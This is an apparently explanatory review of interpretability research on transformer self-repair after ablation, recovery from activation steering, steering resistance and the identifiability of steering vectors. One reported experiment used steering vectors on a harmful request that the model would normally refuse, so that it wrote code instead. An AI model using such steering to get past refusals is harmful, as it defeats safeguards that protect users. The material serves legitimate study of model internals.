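H is the loss at the output and D is the direct contribution that the researchers removed. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

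When the ten heads most important for retrieving the right name were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Reduced copy suppression contributed 0.32 of these and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

Normalisation partly compensates for a removed head even when no other component changes its output. It divides the final stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, so if removing a head shortens the stream from 10 to 9, the rest is scaled up by 10/9. Suppose the right token had a logit of 12, of which the head supplied 3. Removing the head leaves 9, which rescaling raises to 10, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. Because rescaling only multiplies what remains, it cannot restore a preference that has gone completely.

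Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in Pythia models, where the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so no later block can compensate when a head in the last layer is removed. They still found self-repair there. Replacing one such head's output with its output on other text shortened the residual stream on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and setting the output to zero shortened it on all of them. Setting a last-layer head's output to zero could even raise the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token.

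They estimate that, across many layers, normalisation makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this figure only a rough guide. Other experiments give normalisation a smaller role. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backups for the name movers kept about 80% of the importance they had gained. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation. They replaced a signal with its opposite instead of removing it, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. These percentages have different denominators, so they don't contradict one another, but normalisation's contribution seems to depend a lot on the intervention.

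### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components are active all along and respond in proportion to how much of the signal is missing. If so, the word "backup" is misleading, because it suggests a component that waits until something fails.

They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the experimenters varied their signal by a strength λ. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1, it has its activation on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict, and found that the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

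E = b + γλ

A component with b = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the normal run, which counts against the right verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes +1. A researcher who compared only these two points might conclude that a backup had switched on. But at λ = 0.5 the contribution is 0, exactly halfway between the two values, which would be a coincidence if the component responded only after a failure.

Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of ten heads tested in GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

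The data from Gong and colleagues are compatible with this account, although the researchers describe the backups as dormant. The backups for the name movers already contributed 0.57 logits in the normal run, and this grew gradually as the experimenters removed more name movers. The main evidence for the straight line is still narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task in detail and selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested between the fitted points, where any smooth response would look fairly straight. Three of the ten heads in the name circuit did not fit.

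Their method also exposes a problem with ordinary ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 3. The false statement puts the neuron 1 below neutral, but setting it to zero puts it 3 below. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore replaces its signal with a "false" signal three times the normal strength. Some of the model's apparent response to losing information may actually be a response to this strong wrong signal.

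### Why models have redundant pathways

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backups they found. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero at each training step, which favors networks that still work when any one part is missing. McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in their Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may increase it.

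McGrath and colleagues suggest a different explanation to replace this one. If training updates occasionally break a component, they act as a natural form of dropout, and the network would benefit from being able to cope with the loss. They present this as conjecture, and none of the self-repair experiments described here tests it.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers reduce the remaining error in a draft answer held in the residual stream. On this view, several heads can copy a name, but the earliest one normally does so and leaves a signal that the name has been copied. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head copies the name instead, without needing to be a dedicated backup.

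Some direct evidence supports this hypothesis. Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they begin doing so in the name task when researchers give them the stream that the main name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output back to its own input. In one GPT-2 Medium head, this reduced the head's direct effect, and larger additions reduced it further, as expected if the output signals that the head's task is complete. But other heads responded by contributing more, and some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, didn't seem to have replacements. The hypothesis probably describes some tasks and not others, and it is unlikely to apply to a task that needs several steps in a fixed order.

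Redundancy could also come from many circuits that each predict part of the answer. Some interpretability researchers conjecture that larger models have more circuits that can each make common predictions well enough alone. Destroying 95% of the circuits might drastically change the output of a small model like GPT-2, but in a model like GPT-4 the remaining 5% could still get most easy tokens roughly right.

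The best evidence on model size comes from Gupta and colleagues, and it doesn't fit a simple version of this conjecture. They tested the name task on six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They estimated that after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits, the right name's lead would rise by 0.05 in the smallest model, where the other components more than made up the loss, and would fall by 0.38 in the largest.

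Most of the difference came from copy suppression. In the smallest model, reduced suppression offset about 73% of the removed contribution, compared with just over 10% in the largest. The smallest model had much more suppression that could be reduced, about 1.1 logits in the normal run compared with 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and correct it later, while larger ones build it up more precisely. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead did rise above its final value and then fall, while in the two largest it peaked at the output.

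The larger models still had backups. In a test that removed about 0.85 logits from the 12-billion-parameter model, preventing the main responding heads from changing their output raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Yet the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07 logits, perhaps because other heads changed in the opposite direction. The helpful response was also spread across more heads in the largest model, where it took 34 heads to cover 90% of it, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

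Larger models therefore compensated less on this task. That doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about how much of a model someone can destroy before common predictions fail. Gupta and colleagues removed equal amounts of direct contribution, not equal shares of each model's circuits. They found 389 heads involved in retrieving names in the largest model and 98 in the smallest. The conjecture might lead one to expect that difference, but the largest model also has far more heads overall. The conjecture remains plausible and largely untested.

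### Importance scores for single sites

When components are redundant, the importance of each depends on which others are working. Researchers who score each component by removing it will underrate those that others can replace. In the first example, the head would score 1.2 by removal, which measures what the model loses without it, and 3.0 by direct effect, which measures what the head supplies in the normal run. Neither score is uniquely correct, because they measure different things.

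A backup can be harder to spot than the component it replaces. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these three measurements could separate them. In the name circuit, where the backups are partly active, the best score computed from the intact model ranked a backup above another head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

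Their own method removes the known main route, then measures how much more important every other head becomes. It ranked the backups correctly 94.1% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the method depended on removing the right heads, not just on damaging the model. It was much worse at predicting repair in general. Across twelve tests covering four types of head, its average rank correlation with measured repair was only about 0.12.

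The method also requires researchers to know the main route already. Otherwise, they would have to test combinations of heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have many more. Testing components individually can miss some that matter. In D8, one of the edges that carried the hidden bit looked unimportant alone but contributed a good deal as part of a set.

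Rushing and Nanda think the problem is often manageable for circuit analysis. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank near the top even if their scores are 60% too low. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial and roughly even across components, but it fails on some prompts because repair is complete or affects some components much more than others.

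A site with a low importance score can still be useful for steering. Suppose either of two routes is enough to produce a result. Removing one does nothing, so its site scores zero, but a vector that activates that route could still produce the result when neither route is active. To suppress the result, the vector would have to affect both. If the result needs both routes, changing one is enough to suppress it but not to produce it. A single importance score therefore doesn't show whether a vector added at a site can produce the result or suppress it, even if later layers don't undo part of that vector.

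## How models recover from steering

Removing a component takes information away from the model, and self-repair makes up for part of the loss. Adding a steering vector leaves the original information in place, so the vector has to outweigh it, and its effect also has to persist through the later layers. Steering can therefore fail even if the model has no backup components.

An added vector can lose its effect in three ways. Later layers can damp it, later layers can retrieve the original information from other tokens, or the model can process its own output and correct what it generates next. The first two can happen while the model computes a single token, but the third requires the model to have already generated some output.

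### Damping and fetching

Suppose a later neuron subtracts 0.7 from a logit for every 1 that earlier components add. If a steering vector adds 2, the neuron subtracts 1.4 and only 0.6 remains. The same neuron would cause self-repair if an earlier component were removed, because it would then subtract less. Cheng and colleagues found an attention head that seems to remove harmful concepts while a refusal steering vector is active.

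A vector can also fade without any component counteracting it. *Angular Steering* (2025) shows that activation length grows exponentially with depth in every model tested. A vector of length 10 is 20% as long as a stream of length 50, but 5% as long once the stream has grown to 200. Each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, so the vector makes up a smaller share of the input to later blocks.

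Later layers can also strengthen a vector's effect. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that the effects of activation steering can amplify across layers and tokens, which makes it unstable. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained at different layers worked about equally well, but the change that an early vector caused in a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. Later layers therefore don't simply receive a weaker copy of the vector, and researchers can't measure damping by checking how much of the original direction remains.

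A model can fetch the unedited information because its attention heads read from other positions. If a vector changes only the last token's activation at layer 8, a head at layer 15 can still read that information from earlier tokens. This may partly explain why the one-layer patch failed in the function-vector experiments by Shih and colleagues.

An edit to the tokens that hold a piece of information has to come before other tokens read it. In the vision-language models that *Line of Sight* (2025) examines, erasing the image tokens in early layers ruined the models' descriptions, but erasing them after layer 12 made almost no difference, presumably because other tokens had already read the image. Steering the image tokens also had less effect in deeper layers. If the edit is instead made to the tokens that read the information, it has to come after their last read or be strong enough to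 outweigh what they read later.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover when part of their input is wrong. They trained small transformers without MLPs on uncorrupted number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers and asked for the next one. The 10-layer model answered correctly 94.9% of the time when 10% of the numbers were replaced by zeros, 67.0% when 30% were replaced, and 22.6% when half were replaced.

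Researchers traced the recovery by restoring activations from the uncorrupted run at some positions and measuring the change in the right answer's logit. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring a clean one. By layers 3 and 4, the clean positions mattered more, because the effects of the corruption had spread to them. In the last layers, nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

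Garg and Beck then made 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer of the 10-layer model attend equally to every available position. With all 8 heads changed, accuracy was 95.3%, 65.0% and 22.5% at the three levels of corruption, almost the same as before. The recovery therefore didn't seem to depend on the heads of any one layer.

These figures are averages over the ten layers, so one layer could still matter a great deal. The other nine layers also kept working normally in each test, and Garg and Beck didn't repeat the ablations in the pretrained models. The comparison with steering is loose because Garg and Beck corrupted the input rather than the activations. When a sequence has a few wrong numbers, the model can still infer the rule from the many correct ones, but a vector added at every token leaves it no unaffected tokens to use.

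Training can strengthen this kind of recovery. The model's accuracy originally fell to 50% at 40% corruption. After fine-tuning on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it didn't fall that far until 90% corruption. Accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed.

### Endogenous steering resistance

A model can also recover after it has started writing the wrong thing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards unrelated topics. To steer a model, they added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature, or latent, at one layer for every generated token. They adjusted the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model split each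 response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, then scored each attempt.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second. The steering vector stayed active throughout, and the second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to optics.

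Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved their answers in less than 1% of responses. No model restarted its answer in 7,892 trials without steering. Llama-3.3-70B recovered at a similar rate, 3.6%, when the steering vectors were made from Wikipedia articles, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

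The difference between models may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues steered the largest model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%. They chose the earlier layer partly because it produced clearer recoveries, which they suspect came from having more layers left to correct the disturbance. The models also differ in architecture and training.

To find latents involved in recovery, the experimenters compared latent activity on matched questions and answers with activity on shuffled pairs. This gave 26 latents, which they set to zero during steering. As a control, they did the same with random latents that were active about as often and as strongly.

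| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No latents removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New questions, no latents removed | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New questions, 26 selected latents removed | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Removing the selected latents cut repeated attempts by 25%, while removing random ones did not reduce them. The results on the new questions are weaker evidence. McKenzie and colleagues report that removing the latents reduced successful recovery by 30–45% on these questions, but the recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, which is a 24% reduction. With about 240 responses in each condition, that is roughly 12 recoveries compared with 9. The latents also don't simply detect off-topic text, since eight of them were more active on matching pairs, and removing only those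 eight also reduced recovery.

Off-topic text alone can trigger a correction, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector to start again. When the experimenters gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response, it started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections improved the answer. When they steered the model on the same questions, it started again only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those attempts succeeded. The active vector therefore makes a correction harder to complete.

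On-topic text also helps the model stay on topic. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared what the model wrote under steering in three conditions. Its text scored 8.7 with no earlier text to continue, 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage, and 54.5 after its own correction. Ordinary on-topic text accounts for nearly half of the improvement. The wording of the correction or some internal mechanism might explain the rest. Selection might also explain part of it, because the experimenters chose these episodes for their successful recoveries but did not choose the comparison texts that way.

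Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Without that instruction, explicit recovery is too rare to explain most failures of steering. Silent recovery may be more common, but McKenzie and colleagues could not measure it reliably, because their broader scoring method gave high scores to many responses that a human judged to show little recovery.

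### A small test with false facts

Steering can also fail before the model writes anything wrong. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes call a caracara (a falcon) an owl. The vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each steering strength, the author measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model solved five simple coding problems.

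The smaller models gave the wrong answer over a range of steering strengths at which they could still write code, while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet. This was an informal test with only three questions and one simple vector for each, so the results justify further investigation but are too weak to rely on.

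The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and more redundant circuits that a single vector can't override. The parallel routes for factual recall make this plausible. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also reports that steering had less effect in larger models, perhaps because more computation followed the vector. Neither experiment tests why larger models are harder to steer. In the name task, Gupta and colleagues found that larger models compensated less for missing heads, but this may differ from resisting an added vector.

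Self-correction is an unlikely explanation here, because an answer would still have counted as containing "owl" if the model had written the word and then corrected itself.

Poor vectors are a strong alternative explanation. Each vector came from one pair of words, and the owl–hawk pair didn't include the right answer, "falcon". The activation at "owl" also comes after the model has read that word, so it may not be good for making the model write it. Yang and colleagues found that trained steering methods tend to have better trade-offs than simple ones like this. The author accepts that a poor method and an unusually hard target may explain why steering was difficult overall, but is more worried by the trend with model size. Poor vectors could produce that trend too, if vectors from a single pair work less well in larger models.

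False facts may be hard to instill by steering in any case. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them.

One commenter recommended steering more layers, which fits the author's explanation because a fact recalled in many layers might need edits in many layers. The same commenter reported no clear limit on model size, up to 12 billion parameters, with a method that steers through the model's weights, though on different tests. Another commenter suggested that larger models have more complex activation patterns, so pushing their activations in a straight line takes them outside their normal range sooner. That would explain the incoherence, whereas redundancy explains only why the right answer survived. Redundant recall remains plausible, but the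 forum test gives little reason to favor it over a poor vector or abnormal activations as the explanation.

### Larger doses, more layers and every token

The simplest way to increase a weak effect is to steer more strongly, but this also increases side effects. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), stronger steering generally increased the target behaviour, but beyond a certain point the model became less fluent and followed instructions less well. Stronger steering also helped less with specific targets than with broad ones.

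*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how strongly models can be steered before they lose other abilities. For seven behaviours in four models, Raj chose the most effective steering dose that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit, then tested that dose on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the doses still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. This rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

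The 1-point test is strict. The lower end of the confidence interval also had to stay within the limit, so a harmless dose could fail by chance. Even doses that passed could damage abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover. A very large dose may also make the effect depend less on the vector's direction. In Qwen, for example, several other vectors of the same length worked about as well as the function vector.

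Steering at several layers can affect pathways that bypass any one of those layers, but the benefit varies by model. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), steering at all layers instead of one raised average adherence to the target behaviours from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral.

Steering some layers may add nothing to the effect. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers the stored values that attention heads copy from earlier tokens. Steering only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect in Qwen and 92% of it in Llama, while steering the late layers did almost nothing.

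Copying one vector to every layer may also be a poor choice. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that vectors trained to work alone at one layer were nearly perpendicular to those trained to work together at all layers. Adding several vectors can push activations even further from normal, as *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns. Edits at many layers also make it harder to tell which computation changed. For example, a late edit that pushes directly towards "owl" can make the model write the word without changing how it recalled the fact.

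*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a compromise: steer a few layers, chosen separately for each prompt, and use a gate to withhold steering where appropriate. This could avoid some unnecessary edits, but each chosen layer still needs a vector that works there.

Steering every token changes the activations at the positions from which later heads might read the original information, but it also changes information about everything else in the text. The hidden-bit edit avoided the second effect by acting on a single token, which requires knowing which token holds the value.

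Steering can also change which tokens the heads attend to. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies this in vectors that alter attention queries, which determine where a head attends. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, so shifting attention away from them can hurt performance on unrelated tasks. The paper proposes a method that limits this damage by choosing steering directions that preserve attention to those tokens.

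### How to test for redundancy

To tell whether steering failed because of redundant pathways or a poor vector, researchers could keep the vector and block the alternative pathways. They could also leave the pathways open and replace the vector with activations from a real run. For the caracara question, they could ask the model about a boobook, which is an owl, and save the activations that lead to "owl". If steering still failed with these activations, a badly constructed vector could not be the cause.

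They would first need to identify the components that carry the bird's type to the answer. To show that the routes are redundant, they would leave each route open in turn, block all the others, and check that the model still answered "falcon". They could then compare the following interventions, using the same dose in every test of the original vector.

| Intervention | Answer if redundancy is the cause | Answer if a poor vector is the cause |
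|---|---|---|
| Original vector on one route, all routes open | falcon | falcon |
| Original vector on one route, other routes blocked | owl | falcon |
| Real "owl" activation on one route, all routes open | falcon | owl |
| Real "owl" activations on every route | owl | owl |

If the model had redundant routes and the vector was poor, only the last intervention would produce "owl". If even that failed, the researchers had probably missed a route or intervened in the wrong place.

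Blocking routes might weaken "falcon" so much that adding almost any vector would change the answer. To rule this out, the researchers should check that random vectors of the same length fail, and that blocking unrelated components doesn't help the original vector, even when it does similar damage. They should also score the first word of the answer, before the model can use its own output to correct it.

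Shih and colleagues patched every later layer as a reference. This included the last layer, which already contained the answer, so the patch was bound to work however many routes the model had. Researchers should make such patches before the answer forms.

To separate fetching from other kinds of redundancy, the researchers could also steer the final token and stop later heads from reading the word "caracara". If the vector began to work, and blocking the same heads from reading other words didn't help, the model had probably been fetching the original information again.

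Repeating the experiment across model sizes would test the forum author's explanation. If larger models have more redundant recall, patching one route should become less effective as models grow, while patching every route should remain effective. If patching one route worked equally well at every size, redundancy would not explain the trend, and the next thing to try would be a better vector.

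## Why many different directions produce the same behaviour

Quite different vectors, added at the same layer, sometimes produce the same behaviour. This is a different kind of redundancy from the redundant pathways that can make a steering vector fail. Braun and colleagues saw a mild form of it when vectors from seven types of prompt worked about equally well, although some pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.07.

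When many vectors produce the same behaviour, each may act through a separate circuit, or they may all act through one circuit that responds to many directions. These two cases have different consequences for anyone trying to control the model.

### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors for code

In 2024, an interpretability researcher tested an extreme case of this in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model. Its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so it can hold at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors. The researcher started with a vector of length 7, found by an automated search, that made the model answer in Python code.

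Let F stand for the layers that turn activations at layer 8 into activations at layer 16, and let θ₀ be the first vector. The experimenter trained a new vector θ to make

F(h + θ) ≈ F(h + θ₀)

while keeping θ orthogonal to θ₀ and to every other vector found so far. This objective doesn't mention code. It only asks for the same activations eight layers later.

The method produced 1,558 vectors before later ones shrank towards zero. The experimenter judged them by reading what the model wrote, mainly in reply to a harmful request that it would normally refuse. More than 800 vectors made the model write code. Most of the code was Python, but vector 893 produced what looked like JavaScript, and vector 894 produced a refusal with scraps of code. From about vector 1,032, most outputs contained no code, and from about vector 1,300, most were ordinary refusals.

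The new vectors had a length of about 20, nearly three times that of the first, and they stopped working when the experimenter shortened them to 7. The average of the first two vectors sometimes produced code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes a mixture. The averages of the first three and the first twenty produced no code.

That experiment used one small model, and the outputs varied from run to run. Orthogonal replacements may also be harder to find for other behaviours. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained vectors to improve a model's mathematics, then trained two more, at layers 14 and 15, that had to be orthogonal to the original. Neither matched the original's performance. The training rewarded correct answers instead of copying known activations, and rewarding answers may be a harder way to find a replacement.

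### How many orthogonal vectors can share one direction

Perhaps the later layers respond to only one direction, g, and every vector that produces the behaviour has a small component along it. Vectors that are orthogonal to one another can all have a positive component along g. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both have a positive component along (1, 0).

There is a limit to how many vectors can do this. The squared cosines between g and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. If n vectors each have a cosine of at least δ with g, then nδ² ≤ 1, so

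n ≤ 1/δ²

At a cosine of 0.3 with g, there can be only 11 vectors. For 800 vectors, the cosine δ can be at most about 0.035. A vector's push along g is its length times its cosine, so a vector of length 20 has a push of 20 × 0.035 ≈ 0.71. The first vector, which has a length of 7, would need a cosine of about 0.10 to have the same push.

Researchers who discussed the result at the time estimated the vectors' cosines with the true direction. One suggested that they might be about 0.3, which is far too high for 800 vectors. Another calculated a maximum of 0.05 for the 800 and estimated 0.15 for the first vector, but counted each pair of vectors once instead of twice. This made the limit on the number of vectors about 2/δ² instead of 1/δ². Correcting it gives cosines of 0.035 and 0.10.

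A single direction g would explain why the new vectors were longer, since a vector with a smaller cosine with g must be longer to have the same effect. It would also explain why the search stopped finding vectors that worked. Once 800 mutually orthogonal vectors with cosines of 0.035 account for all of g, every remaining direction is orthogonal to g and has no effect. However, this isn't independent support, because 0.035 was calculated from the number of vectors that worked.

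The explanation also implies that many random vectors should make the model write code. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and g has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so 0.035 is 1.6 standard deviations above zero. At least 5% of random vectors of length 20 would therefore have a large enough component along g. An easy test would be to add a few hundred such vectors and count how often the model writes code.

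### Why the averages failed

The failed averages are stronger evidence against a single direction. If every vector pushes by 0.71 along g, so does their average. The parts that point elsewhere mostly cancel, so averaging n orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√n. The average of twenty is therefore only 4.5 long but still pushes by 0.71 along g. If g alone produced the behaviour, this average should work at least as well as any one of the vectors, yet the model refused.

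The explanation still fails when normalisation is taken into account, because normalisation divides the steering vector and the rest of the residual stream by the same number, which gives the long vectors no relative advantage.

One commenter suggested that the averages failed because they were too short. An average of eight or more vectors has a length of about 7 or less, and the individual vectors had already failed at that length. The experimenter then multiplied averages of the first n vectors by √n, which restored their length to 20, and the model wrote code again.

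This result shows that an average can point in a useful direction, but the single-direction explanation still fails. If only the push along g mattered, the average would have worked without the extra length.

The effect therefore seems to grow faster than the vector's length. One simple rule that would fit is that the effect depends on the squared length of the part of the vector that lies in a large subspace. The table compares this rule with a linear push along g, giving the squared length as a share of its value for one vector of length 20.

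| Vector added | Push along g | Squared length | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, length 20 | 0.71 | 1 | code |
| One vector, shortened to 7 | 0.25 | 0.12 | no code |
| Average of 20 vectors | 0.71 | 0.05 | refusal |
| Average of 20, restored to length 20 | 3.16 | 1 | code, for averages of the first n |

Under the linear rule, a single vector and the average of twenty give the same push, but only the single vector works. The squared rule separates all the successes from all the failures. Qwen's MLPs multiply two weighted sums of the same input, so they could produce an effect that grows with the square. Reversing a vector would test the squared rule, because the linear push would change sign but the squared length would stay the same. If the squared rule is right, the reversed vector should still produce code. Other non-linear rules could fit the few observations equally well.

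Another suggestion was that each vector promotes one token common in code, and the model then continues in the same style. This could explain why averages of the vectors fail, since an average might not promote any one token enough. The suggestion is less plausible because rescaled averages succeed, although weakly promoting many code tokens might be enough to start a program.

### Different inputs with the same result

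Because layers 9 to 16 are non-linear, they can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. Another researcher tested this by adding the code vectors while the model processed the question "How do I feed the cat?". The layer-16 activations produced by the later vectors had high cosine similarity to those produced by the first. The similarity was lower for the last vectors, which also produced code less reliably. Random vectors gave low similarities, so the high values weren't typical of all activations at that layer.

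The convergence is unsurprising, because the experimenter had trained every vector to reproduce the same layer-16 activations. The new finding is that so many such vectors exist. The experiment does not show which components turned the different inputs into the same result.

The vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* converge somewhat without that objective. The paper trained one vector at a time to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics, then measured the average change each vector caused at the end of the network. The changes from different layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, except for the last-layer vector's change, whose similarity to the others was around 0.21.

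### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no steering vector is identifiable from a model's outputs, meaning that some other direction always produces the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength.

Their proof uses the Jacobian, a matrix J that records how much each output logit responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. For a small enough push of strength α, the logits are approximately

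o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ contains the logits without steering. Now suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on any logit, so that Jv₀ = 0. Such vectors form the null space of J. Adding one to v changes nothing:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

For example, if a model's activations have three entries and its outputs depend only on the first two, then the steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) have identical effects. The third entry can be any number, so infinitely many vectors have this same effect.

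Collecting more outputs doesn't help if v₀ has no effect on any prompt. A researcher can still compute one specific vector as a difference of averages, but successful steering with it doesn't show that every part of the vector affects the output or that it is the direction the model uses for formality.

The algebra is correct, but language models may not have such a null space. A matrix must have one if it has more columns than rows. J typically has around 50,000 rows, one per vocabulary token, and only 4,000 columns, one per activation dimension, so every direction could affect the output.

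Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank, the number of directions with a substantial effect, is much smaller. They ignore directions whose effect falls below a threshold, such as one ten-thousandth of the largest effect. Those directions still have weak effects, which a longer vector or a more precise measurement could reveal.

The residual stream makes exact null directions unlikely. It carries an added vector past every later block, so the vector's effect disappears completely only if those blocks cancel it or the final steps remove it. GPT-2 does have one exact null direction. Adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream has no effect, because the model's normalisation subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them. Qwen and Llama models don't subtract the average, so this direction isn't null in them.

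The paper reports an effective rank of 139 out of 2,048 dimensions for Qwen2.5-3B and 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. It describes the null space as 86–94% of activation space, but these ranks would imply 93% and 99%. More seriously, the paper estimates these ranks from how activations vary across 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. With one activation per prompt, that method can find at most 199 directions, however many affect the output.

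Variation in the activations is also the wrong measure. The dormant value in Makelov and colleagues' toy network never varied, so this method would have counted it as null, but steering it changed the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath add a second argument that doesn't depend on a null space. If every activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights are changed to undo it, the model behaves as before, but the steering vector v becomes Av. This shows that a vector's coordinates have no meaning apart from the weights applied to it. Someone choosing a steering vector, however, needs to know whether v and Av do the same thing in one model with fixed weights, and the argument doesn't show that they do.

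The null-space argument by itself also cannot explain the 800 code vectors. If Jv₁ = Jv₂, the average of v₁ and v₂ gives the same result. Since averages of the code vectors failed to give the same result, the equivalence between those vectors must depend on non-linear effects that the proof leaves out.

### How equivalent the tested vectors were

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested whether vectors that differ by an orthogonal component behave alike. For formality, politeness and humour, they computed a steering vector v as the average difference over 50 pairs of prompts. They made a second vector by adding a random component orthogonal to v, then used each vector to generate ten answers to each of 100 new prompts. They automatically scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it showed the trait, based on typical words and features such as sentence length.

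The table gives results averaged over ten random components. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and values below 0.2 usually count as negligible. The correlation shows whether the two vectors gave high and low scores on the same prompts. The last column compares v with the orthogonal component used alone.

| Model and trait | Cohen's d | Correlation | Orthogonal component alone, relative to v |
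|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The small values of d may only reflect how small the added component was. The experimenters chose its size so that the new vector was about as long as v. Adding an orthogonal component always makes v longer, so the component had to be small. If the new vector is 5% longer than v, for instance, their cosine similarity is still 0.95. Vectors that similar should have similar effects whether or not the model has a null space.

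A harder test would add an orthogonal component as long as v, then scale the sum back to v's length. The new vector would have a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with v. If the response were linear and the added component did nothing, the new vector would keep 71% of v's effect. Keeping about 71% would fit that explanation, but keeping nearly 100% would need another one.

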